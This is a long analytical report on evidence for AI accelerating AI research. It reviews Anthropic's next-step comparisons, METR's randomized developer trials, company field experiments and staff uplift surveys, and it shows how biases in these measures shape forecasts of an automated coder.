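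Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took the work off course before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work before that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, with access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

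Across these 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April 2026.

The second figure covers only cases where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If two equally good researchers each independently pick a good next step 64 percent of the time, the second will beat the first in 64 percent of the cases where the first chose badly. The second would do so just as often if the first chose well 95 percent of the time, because the sample would exclude all of those good choices.

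Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and a footnote gives the result for the opposite kind of case. At 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If d is the share of moments at which a researcher takes a detour, the two results combine roughly as follows:

overall win rate = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

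If researchers took a detour at one moment in ten, the model's suggestion would be better about 24 percent of the time. They would have to take detours at 68 percent of moments for the model's suggestion to be better half the time. The calculation is crude, because the 20 percent covers several models and many real decisions fall somewhere between a detour and a strong move. But it shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of cases.

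Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards AI suggestions, and a judge that always favoured them would not have produced 20 percent. But the judge also has the benefit of hindsight about the researcher's choice, while nobody ever tried the model's suggestion. This probably pushes the 64 percent up, because the researcher's choice at a detour is a known mistake, and the 20 percent down, because the choice at a strong move is a known success.

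The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more convincing, since the models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and the true gain could be much smaller than 13 points. The older models may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers were working with Claude when they took these detours, and if the version they were using suggested some of them, the sample would include that model's mistakes as well as the researchers'.

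Anthropic calls the result an early signal that models are getting better at the judgement calls research depends on, which seems fair. A model like this could be useful as a second opinion, but only to a researcher who can tell when to take its advice, because its alternative is usually no better when the researcher is already on a good path.

### Companies reporting on themselves

Almost all of these numbers come from companies describing their own products. OpenAI set the goal of building an AI research intern, chose the measurements and declared the goal met. It then repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about the value businesses can get from its models, as an example of more work becoming worth doing. Two of the academics who worked on *The Shift to Agentic AI* with OpenAI's staff were paid contractors of the company. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research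 are biased towards successes and hard to compare with the human effort involved.

Both companies published results that weaken their case, including the intervention rate at OpenAI and the 20 percent at Anthropic. But outsiders can't check how the companies picked the sessions or whether a human reader would agree with the AI judges. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could repeat the next-step comparison on randomly chosen moments with human judges, which would give a much better idea of how Claude's judgement compares with a researcher's.

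## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

Code counts and agent logs show what people did with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. A randomized controlled trial can measure how AI changes the time work takes, because it randomly assigns when people may use AI. The main trials so far have studied ordinary software developers, not the researchers who build frontier models, so they provide stronger causal evidence, but about a less relevant group.

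### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers who, on average, had worked on their project for five years and contributed 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged about ten years in age and more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

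Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When they finished a task, they sent the code to their project, where another developer usually reviewed it, and they made any changes the reviewer wanted. They reported the total time, including those changes. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

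Random assignment prevents the selection effect that arises when people give AI the tasks it does well, because a coin flip doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how tired the developer feels. Apart from the use of AI, the two sets of tasks can differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance might produce. Each developer worked under both conditions, so a few unusually fast people could not skew the result. The developers had also defined their tasks before the coin flip, so wordier code or extra side projects could not count as higher productivity.

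Luck did leave a small difference. The developers had forecast that the tasks later assigned to AI would take 116 minutes without it, against 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times therefore exaggerates the effect, giving 34 percent more time with AI. Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the difference in log time between tasks with and without AI allowed that have the same forecast, so the percentage effect is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which means tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. This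 is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, with a range from 0.72x to 0.98x.

The interval barely excludes zero, and Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider one with another method that accounts for chance in which developers took part. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a large AI speedup for these developers than for a slowdown.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before their tasks were assigned, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After finishing, they estimated the reduction at 20 percent. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, whose predictions were even less accurate, at 39 and 38 percent respectively.

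A saving of 20 percent corresponds to an uplift of 1.25x, so the developers overestimated their own uplift by a factor of about 1.5. METR (2025) considered presenting this gap as the main result because the evidence for it is stronger than for the slowdown. The measured interval comes close to zero but is far from a 20 percent saving. METR also expects the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown does. If so, this is a serious problem for surveys that ask lab staff how much faster AI makes them. The factor of 1.5 comes from 16 people, though, so it can't serve as a general correction.

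The developers were badly wrong about AI's average effect on their time, but they had some idea of which tasks it would help with most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

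One possible reason for the gap is that working with AI takes less effort, which people may mistake for speed. Some participants said it felt easier, though one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, so they presumably found it useful in some way.

### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens, and METR labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. It then discarded faulty recordings, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they prompted the AI, waited for it and checked its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time on these tasks, and waiting took 4 percent.

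The recordings also provide a check on the reported times. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown is 25 percent by video length and 24 percent by the developers' reports. Developers broke the ban on AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks, and used no AI in about 16 percent of the tasks where it was allowed. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, not of using it on every task.

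This makes the result more puzzling, because a developer who can tell when AI is unhelpful would not use it, and permission would do no harm. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers' optimism explains why they kept using tools that slowed them down. They also knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks most familiar to them. AI performed worse because the projects were large and complex. Its output was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to its code. Much of what they knew about their projects was also not written down. One participant said the model had no information showing that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions.

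The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other explanations of the slowdown. The experiment may have encouraged some developers to overuse AI, though those who said they used it normally showed a similar slowdown. Developers may also have done more than the task required when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour with AI, but a difference that size could be chance, and those who noticed their tasks growing were slowed down less. Developers chose the order of their work after tasks were randomly assigned, so they may have saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no complete record of the developers' working days.

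Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations. The slowdown was 24 percent among developers who used comparable editors with and without AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain it. It was 21 percent among those who completed every task they had committed to. All of these comparisons use small parts of a small dataset, and the researchers call them speculative.

### Objections to the trial

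Sixteen people are too few to represent software developers in general, and METR does not claim they do. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reports that the trial's lead researchers avoided sweeping conclusions. But the result did not depend on one or two people, since 75 percent of the developers were slower with AI.

Rogelberg also exaggerates in writing that the tools were brand new to the participants. Before the trial, 93 percent had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours, and 44 percent had used Cursor. Those with Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as those without, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Much longer practice might still help. The one developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared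 to be about 25 percent faster with AI. However, a second developer, who was slower with AI, later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including both brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

Better habits could also have saved the developers time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code describes repeatedly cleaning up the same minor violations of coding conventions. Stored instructions to the AI would have prevented many of them, but the participant had been too lazy to write any.

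METR accepts the objection that the developers knew the codebases unusually well, and says the result is consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Some participants' experiences fit this. One was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, and thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

The models are also old, since most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. The developers mostly used the best models available then, but the LessWrong participant was struck by how much models had improved a few months later. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might soon speed up developers in this same setting. They had preliminary evidence that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to such tasks, while leaving out documentation or tests that the project required.

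### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on 143 codebases and contributed more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

In February 2026 METR reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both intervals include no change. METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing.

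A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time by 10 percent on five of them and by 60 percent on the other five, saving 35 percent overall. The developer knows that a coin flip will decide whether they can use AI on each task they submit, so they hold back three of the five that AI would speed up most. Across the remaining seven tasks, AI saves only 24 percent. The coin flip is still fair, so 24 percent is correct for those seven tasks, but it is too low for the developer's work as a whole.

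Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks for this reason. More developers than before also said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and those who refused to take part probably expected the most from AI. The lower pay may have made both problems worse.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more damaging than withholding tasks from the study, because it happens after random assignment and can make the two groups of tasks differ. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they have to work without AI, the tasks left in that group are shorter, and AI looks less useful than it is. Adjusting for forecast times corrects only part of this bias.

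METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. That depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. In the 2025 trial they could, even though they overestimated the average saving. The blogger TFD (2026) found similar evidence in the new data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates that AI reduced the time spent by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. The saving was 6 percent across all tasks and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

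TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of the observed range. This gave a time saving of about 20 percent, an uplift of 1.25x. TFD offers this only as a rough illustration, because no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how large the gains were on the missing ones, which could have been far outside the observed range. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4 percent. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, so AI halves the total, but a trial without the 20-hour task would find a saving of only 4 percent. However, few people would spend 20 hours on a minor improvement without AI, and the 18 hours saved on a task they would otherwise have skipped are not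 a real gain.

### Timing people who run several agents

By late 2025 many developers were working on something else while an agent ran, and some were using several agents at once, which makes it unclear how long a task took. For example, a developer might start agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, switch between them, and finish all three by ten, when each would have taken an hour by hand. If the developer reports an hour for each task, AI appears to have saved no time, although they did three hours of work in one. If they report only the time they spent paying attention to each task, about 20 minutes, AI appears to make them three times as fast.

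The two conditions can also interfere with each other. While an agent works on one task, the developer might start another on which the trial forbids AI. The developer then loses little time while the agent runs, but the manual task may take longer because they keep stopping to check on the agent. METR judged reporting problems like these less serious than the missing tasks. These problems would matter far more at OpenAI, given how many hours its researchers' agents run.

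Becker and colleagues noted that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if the time with AI stayed the same. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic finding that learners who delegated code to AI scored 17 percent lower on comprehension. The effect on METR's developers may be small because they had a median of ten years' experience, but any loss of skill would bias the estimate of AI's benefit upwards.

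METR believes, partly from interviews with participants, that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The estimates alone are too uncertain to support that wording, but they have moved in the expected direction and their main bias is downwards, so a real speed-up is likely, though its size is unknown.

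METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part, but they would cover less of the participants' ordinary work. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent people from withholding any, but the trial would lose the realism that made the first one valuable. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but even more of AI's heaviest users would refuse to join.

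### Trials inside companies

In one of the earliest trials, researchers at Microsoft, GitHub and elsewhere asked developers to build a simple web server (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Developers with GitHub's assistant Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on.

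Google ran a trial closer to its engineers' real jobs, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). In it, 96 engineers added a logging service to existing code, half of them using AI features that completed code or wrote it from a description. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI saved 21 percent of the time, but the interval runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more. Familiarity with the code probably made AI less useful in METR's trial, but none of Google's engineers knew the code they had to edit. Engineers who frequently used AI tools before the trial did not gain significantly more from them, which is further weak evidence that lack of practice was not the main problem in early trials.

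The largest completed trials took place during normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, in which a random subset of developers got access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points, or an interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. According to Paradis and colleagues, the measure was pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and developers can produce more of those by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

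| Trial | Developers | Work | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | recruited for the trial | one simple set task | 55.8% faster | not given here |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 at Google | one realistic set task | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | their normal work | 26% more tasks | about 6% to 46% more |
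| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | their own tasks | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, follow-up | 10 from the first trial | their own tasks | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, follow-up | 47 new developers | their own tasks | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The rows differ in tools, people, tasks and measures, so an average of them would mean little. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A single study typically used five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support any simple claim that holds in every context.

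A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), took place over one day in August 2026 at an Indian IT firm. It randomized 6,806 employees, of whom about 5,000 were expected to attend. The registration contains the design but no results. Some participants get no AI, some get Copilot with a weaker Claude model, and some get Copilot with stronger ones as well. Each has two blocks of three and a half hours to complete programming tasks, and hidden automated tests determine their scores.

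This design deals with several of METR's problems. Participants cannot withhold tasks, and they learn whether they have AI only when they log in. The score depends on how much they get done in a fixed time, so running several agents at once does not distort the measurement. However, the researchers removed any task that the strongest available model could solve on its first attempt, given the written instructions. That makes the trial a better test of what people add to AI, but it excludes the work on which AI would probably save the most time.

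Studies without random assignment cover newer agents in normal use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracks Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of agents early that year. They merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used GitHub's Copilot CLI, and 11.4 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code, than in weeks when they used neither. Comparing engineers with themselves removes lasting differences between them. However, engineers have more reason to open a coding agent in weeks when they have a lot of code to write, so some of the increase may come from the workload.

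### From outside developers to lab researchers

Most of the differences between lab researchers and METR's developers should make AI more useful to the researchers. Much of the researchers' code is new, written for a single experiment, and does not have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old public project. They also have stronger models and far larger budgets for using them. A lab's main training code is probably more like METR's projects, because it is large, errors in it are expensive, and a few people know it very well. A lab could therefore get large gains on experimental scripts and much smaller ones on its main training code.

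The timing also differs. METR reported its follow-up in February 2026, and most of the growth in Anthropic's merged code came that year. The follow-up's uplift of 1.2x or less therefore does not contradict a much higher figure for Anthropic's staff in mid-2026.

The trials also measure only part of a researcher's job. METR's tasks left out design discussions, reviewing other people's code and waiting for training runs. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI cuts that part by 18 percent, Amdahl's law gives an overall uplift of only 1.08x. Even a large gain in coding can shrink before it reaches the final product, as the figures on software releases outside the labs showed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern, without random assignment, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Successive AI tools raised commits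 by a cumulative 180 percent but releases by much less, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to human bottlenecks. Lab researchers probably face similar bottlenecks, since they still have to decide what to build and whether the results are right.

A lab could run a more relevant trial on its own staff by giving each new internal model to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how quickly the two groups complete experiments planned in advance. Everyone would still have AI, so few people would have a reason to drop out. Forbidding AI for half of their tasks would slow down valuable work and probably meet even more resistance than METR did. The trial would show how much each new model speeds up work on its successors, but not the total speedup over working without AI.

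## Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work

Surveying staff costs almost nothing, whereas a trial inside a frontier lab would be expensive and unpopular. Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly since 2025, and their estimates of their own speedup have risen from about 1.5x to about 12x. A survey can also cover the whole job, including the planning and discussion that METR's trials left out. Its main weakness is that respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

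### From 1.5x to 12x in fourteen months

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and estimated their productivity gain at 50 percent, two to three times the gain of a year earlier. They gave the earlier figure from memory, in a section of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* that they answered "as of 12 months ago". Anyone who had joined since then had to recall a different job.

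Anthropic publishes system cards with its new models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gave a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x. Fewer than 20 people answered, and a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers 16 people, whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x with a mean of 2.52x. Without the highest answer, the mean would have been about 2.15x.

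In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had not released publicly. The median respondent reported producing about 4x as much output as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The highest and least formal estimate comes from Anthropic, whose staff said in October 2026 that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this number comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. Everyone in a Slack channel can see the reactions, so early votes may have influenced later ones.

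For comparison, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR recruited them largely through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI or used it unusually often.

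METR also listed five earlier surveys of people who do similar work to staff at the major AI companies. Four were Anthropic's, and the other was METR's own questionnaire for the 16 developers in its first trial.

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | productivity | about 1.5x |
| November 2025 | fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | productivity with Opus 4.5 | median 2x, mean above 3x |
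| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | productivity with Opus 4.6 | mean 2.5x |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | value of their work | median 1.4x to 2x |
| February to April 2026 | the same 349 | speed | median 3x |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | output with Mythos Preview | median about 4x |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff voting on Slack | speed with the best internal model | average about 12x |

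### What "four times" can mean

The gap between speed and value in METR's survey arises because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does not speed up the other nine tenths, repeating the week without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. This person could honestly report being 3.9 times faster, but they would never have built the website without AI. If the website is worth a full day of their ordinary work, twice the time it took, the value of their week has risen by only 10 percent.

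METR therefore asked about value in three ways: how long it would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent (with the same skills but no AI) the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. The answers correlated only moderately. METR had intended the fraction to match the answer about time, but it did not. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher, since people working in parallel are less efficient than one faster person, but found no clear difference. Respondents evidently had only a rough sense of what they were estimating.

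Estimates for single tasks can be much higher than for a whole job. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time saving was about 1.5x to 13x, but only on tasks that people had chosen to do with Claude Code. Someone who works 13 times as fast on tasks that used to take up a fifth of their time, and no faster on the rest, completes their old workload only 1.23 times as fast.

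Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly distinguishes serial uplift, his preferred measure, from "current work acceleration". Serial uplift counts meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding, while current work acceleration is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. In the website example, current work acceleration is 3.9x and serial uplift is perhaps 1.1x. He also warns against converting the share of work that AI does into uplift, because people may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to instruct the AI.

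Greenblatt called the 4x figure unclear before Anthropic had explained the question behind it. The wording Anthropic later gave solves part of the problem by excluding projects that people took on only because AI made them easy. It does not exclude extra work within a project, such as a tenth version of a chart, and "output" could mean either the amount of work or its value. The 4x figure probably falls between Greenblatt's two measures.

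### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial uplift of 4x, and part of his argument concerns what would follow if it did. He assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from more training compute. He combines this with the rule of thumb, introduced earlier, that research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 when experiment compute is fixed. For a serial uplift of L:

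speed of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

At an uplift of 4x (L = 4), research on algorithms would go about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. The overall pace would double at an uplift of about 5.3x. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic was 1.55x, which would make progress about 18 percent faster. If the uplift were really 12x, progress would be almost three times as fast.

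He said that evidence of a true 4x would radically change his forecasts, cutting his median estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from four years away to about 1.3. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.

Anthropic's statements are hard to reconcile with a literal 4x. It estimated that doubling its overall progress with AI would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If it had observed 4x, the required uplift would be 40x, which by Greenblatt's formula would yield more than fivefold progress. Anthropic may believe that extra labour speeds up progress far less than Greenblatt thinks it does. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that the company sees its survey as a record of general impressions, not a measure of any exact kind of uplift. His understanding was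 that Anthropic employees who had thought about serial uplift in detail put it closer to 1.5x than 4x.

The argument is weaker when it uses the observed pace of progress to rule out a 4x uplift. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. A fourfold uplift would make AI progress only 1.34 times as fast at 0.3, which would be hard to see in noisy capability scores, but 2.1 times as fast at 0.7, which would be hard to miss. Capability scores also lag behind research. Staff answered in March 2026 about a new model, so the pace of progress that spring is weak evidence about the uplift it gave them.

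Greenblatt's 1.55x is itself a guess, which he describes as low-confidence and low-precision. It is well below the 2.5x that Kwa later inferred from Anthropic's code volume. The two estimates differ partly because they refer to different months and partly because Kwa gives more weight to the extra code.

### How the questions affect the answers

Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

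The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the chance was 1 percent had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 45 percent. METR considered this a significant flaw and recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

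METR considered the small sample and the framing to be lesser problems. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was a main input for ruling a safety threshold in or out, and the table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that the company had strongly pressured the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

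These flaws would mostly make a model look less capable, so they do not show that the 2.5x figure from the same period was too high. The two questions may have opposite biases, since staff who enjoy using a tool can overrate how much it helps them while underrating how soon it could replace a colleague. One of METR's criticisms does apply to both questions. After running its trials, METR doubts that people can accurately report AI's effect on their work, however neutral the wording.

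Anthropic accepts much of this criticism of the March poll. It says the true uplift was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cites METR's findings on overestimation. It still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

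METR tried to check the most extreme answers in its own survey. Seven respondents gave at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR found public work by only two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what AI could do did not match its own experience. A fifth respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

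METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They know about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large productivity gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers receive most of the benefit from higher productivity, so what an employee would pay is a poor measure of that benefit. Some respondents named a sum larger than their estimated pay.

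METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge gains in value better than the staff. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even though they would not be a representative sample. Either approach would probably give better estimates than a quick poll of everyone.

### Whether a biased survey can show a trend

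Even if staff always exaggerate, the rise in their answers might still be informative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on this argument. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses uplift minus one, which is the part of a person's output that AI adds and is zero when AI makes no difference.

They read Anthropic's surveys as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. They call the 4x a geometric mean from April, while Anthropic calls it a median from March. They may have used the April date because Anthropic published the figure that month. A geometric mean averages ratios, so 2x and 8x average to 4x, and it is often close to the median for answers like these.

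They then adjust for Mythos Preview scoring above the long-term trend on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Because they want to link uplift to capability, they date the model to when a lab on the earlier trend would have reached the same score. This spreads the same 3.6 doublings over about a year, giving a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's own median is five months, partly because he defers to other researchers whose impression is that uplift grows more slowly.

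The forecast follows from three numbers. Kokotajlo puts coding uplift in August 2026 at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. With a doubling time of d months, the wait is:

months = d × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25 × d

A doubling time of five months gives about 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends less on the starting level than on the doubling time. If uplift in August was really 1.7x, the date would move by less than three months.

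| Doubling time | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Anthropic's surveys, uncorrected | spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | the same, corrected for Mythos Preview | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 6.9 months | METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | early 2029 |

The last row comes from applying the same calculation to METR's survey, in which the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Respondents answered both questions in one sitting and with the same wording, so the comparison is more consistent than one between separate Anthropic polls. But most of them had no access to models like Mythos Preview, and the question was about the value of all their work, so slower growth is unsurprising. They also estimated the 1.3x from memory, though it agrees with how much faster the developers in METR's 2025 trial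 felt they were working at the time.

A constant bias could leave the trend unchanged or hide a steeper one, depending on what staff overstate. If they always report twice the true benefit of AI, the true uplift rose from 1.125x to 2.5x, and uplift minus one still grew twelvefold. If they instead always overstate their total output by 20 percent, the true uplift rose from 1.04x to 3.33x, and uplift minus one grew 56-fold, much faster than reported. With the 50 percent overstatement from METR's trial, the starting uplift would be below 1x, and a doubling time would be meaningless.

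A growing bias can therefore explain the increase, though a constant one cannot. If the 1.25x estimate was accurate and the true value in March was Greenblatt's 1.55x, uplift minus one rose only from 0.25 to 0.55, which gives a doubling time of about six months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the bias has been increasing significantly.

There are good reasons to think it has. As agents improve, people give them more low-value work that would have taken very long by hand, as in the website example. This raises people's estimates of their speed much more than it raises the value of their work. People also lose their sense of how long things take without AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. And once a company has published an estimate of 4x, its staff have that number in mind when they answer the next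 poll. Wider knowledge of METR's trial would have the opposite effect, though probably less outside METR than within it.

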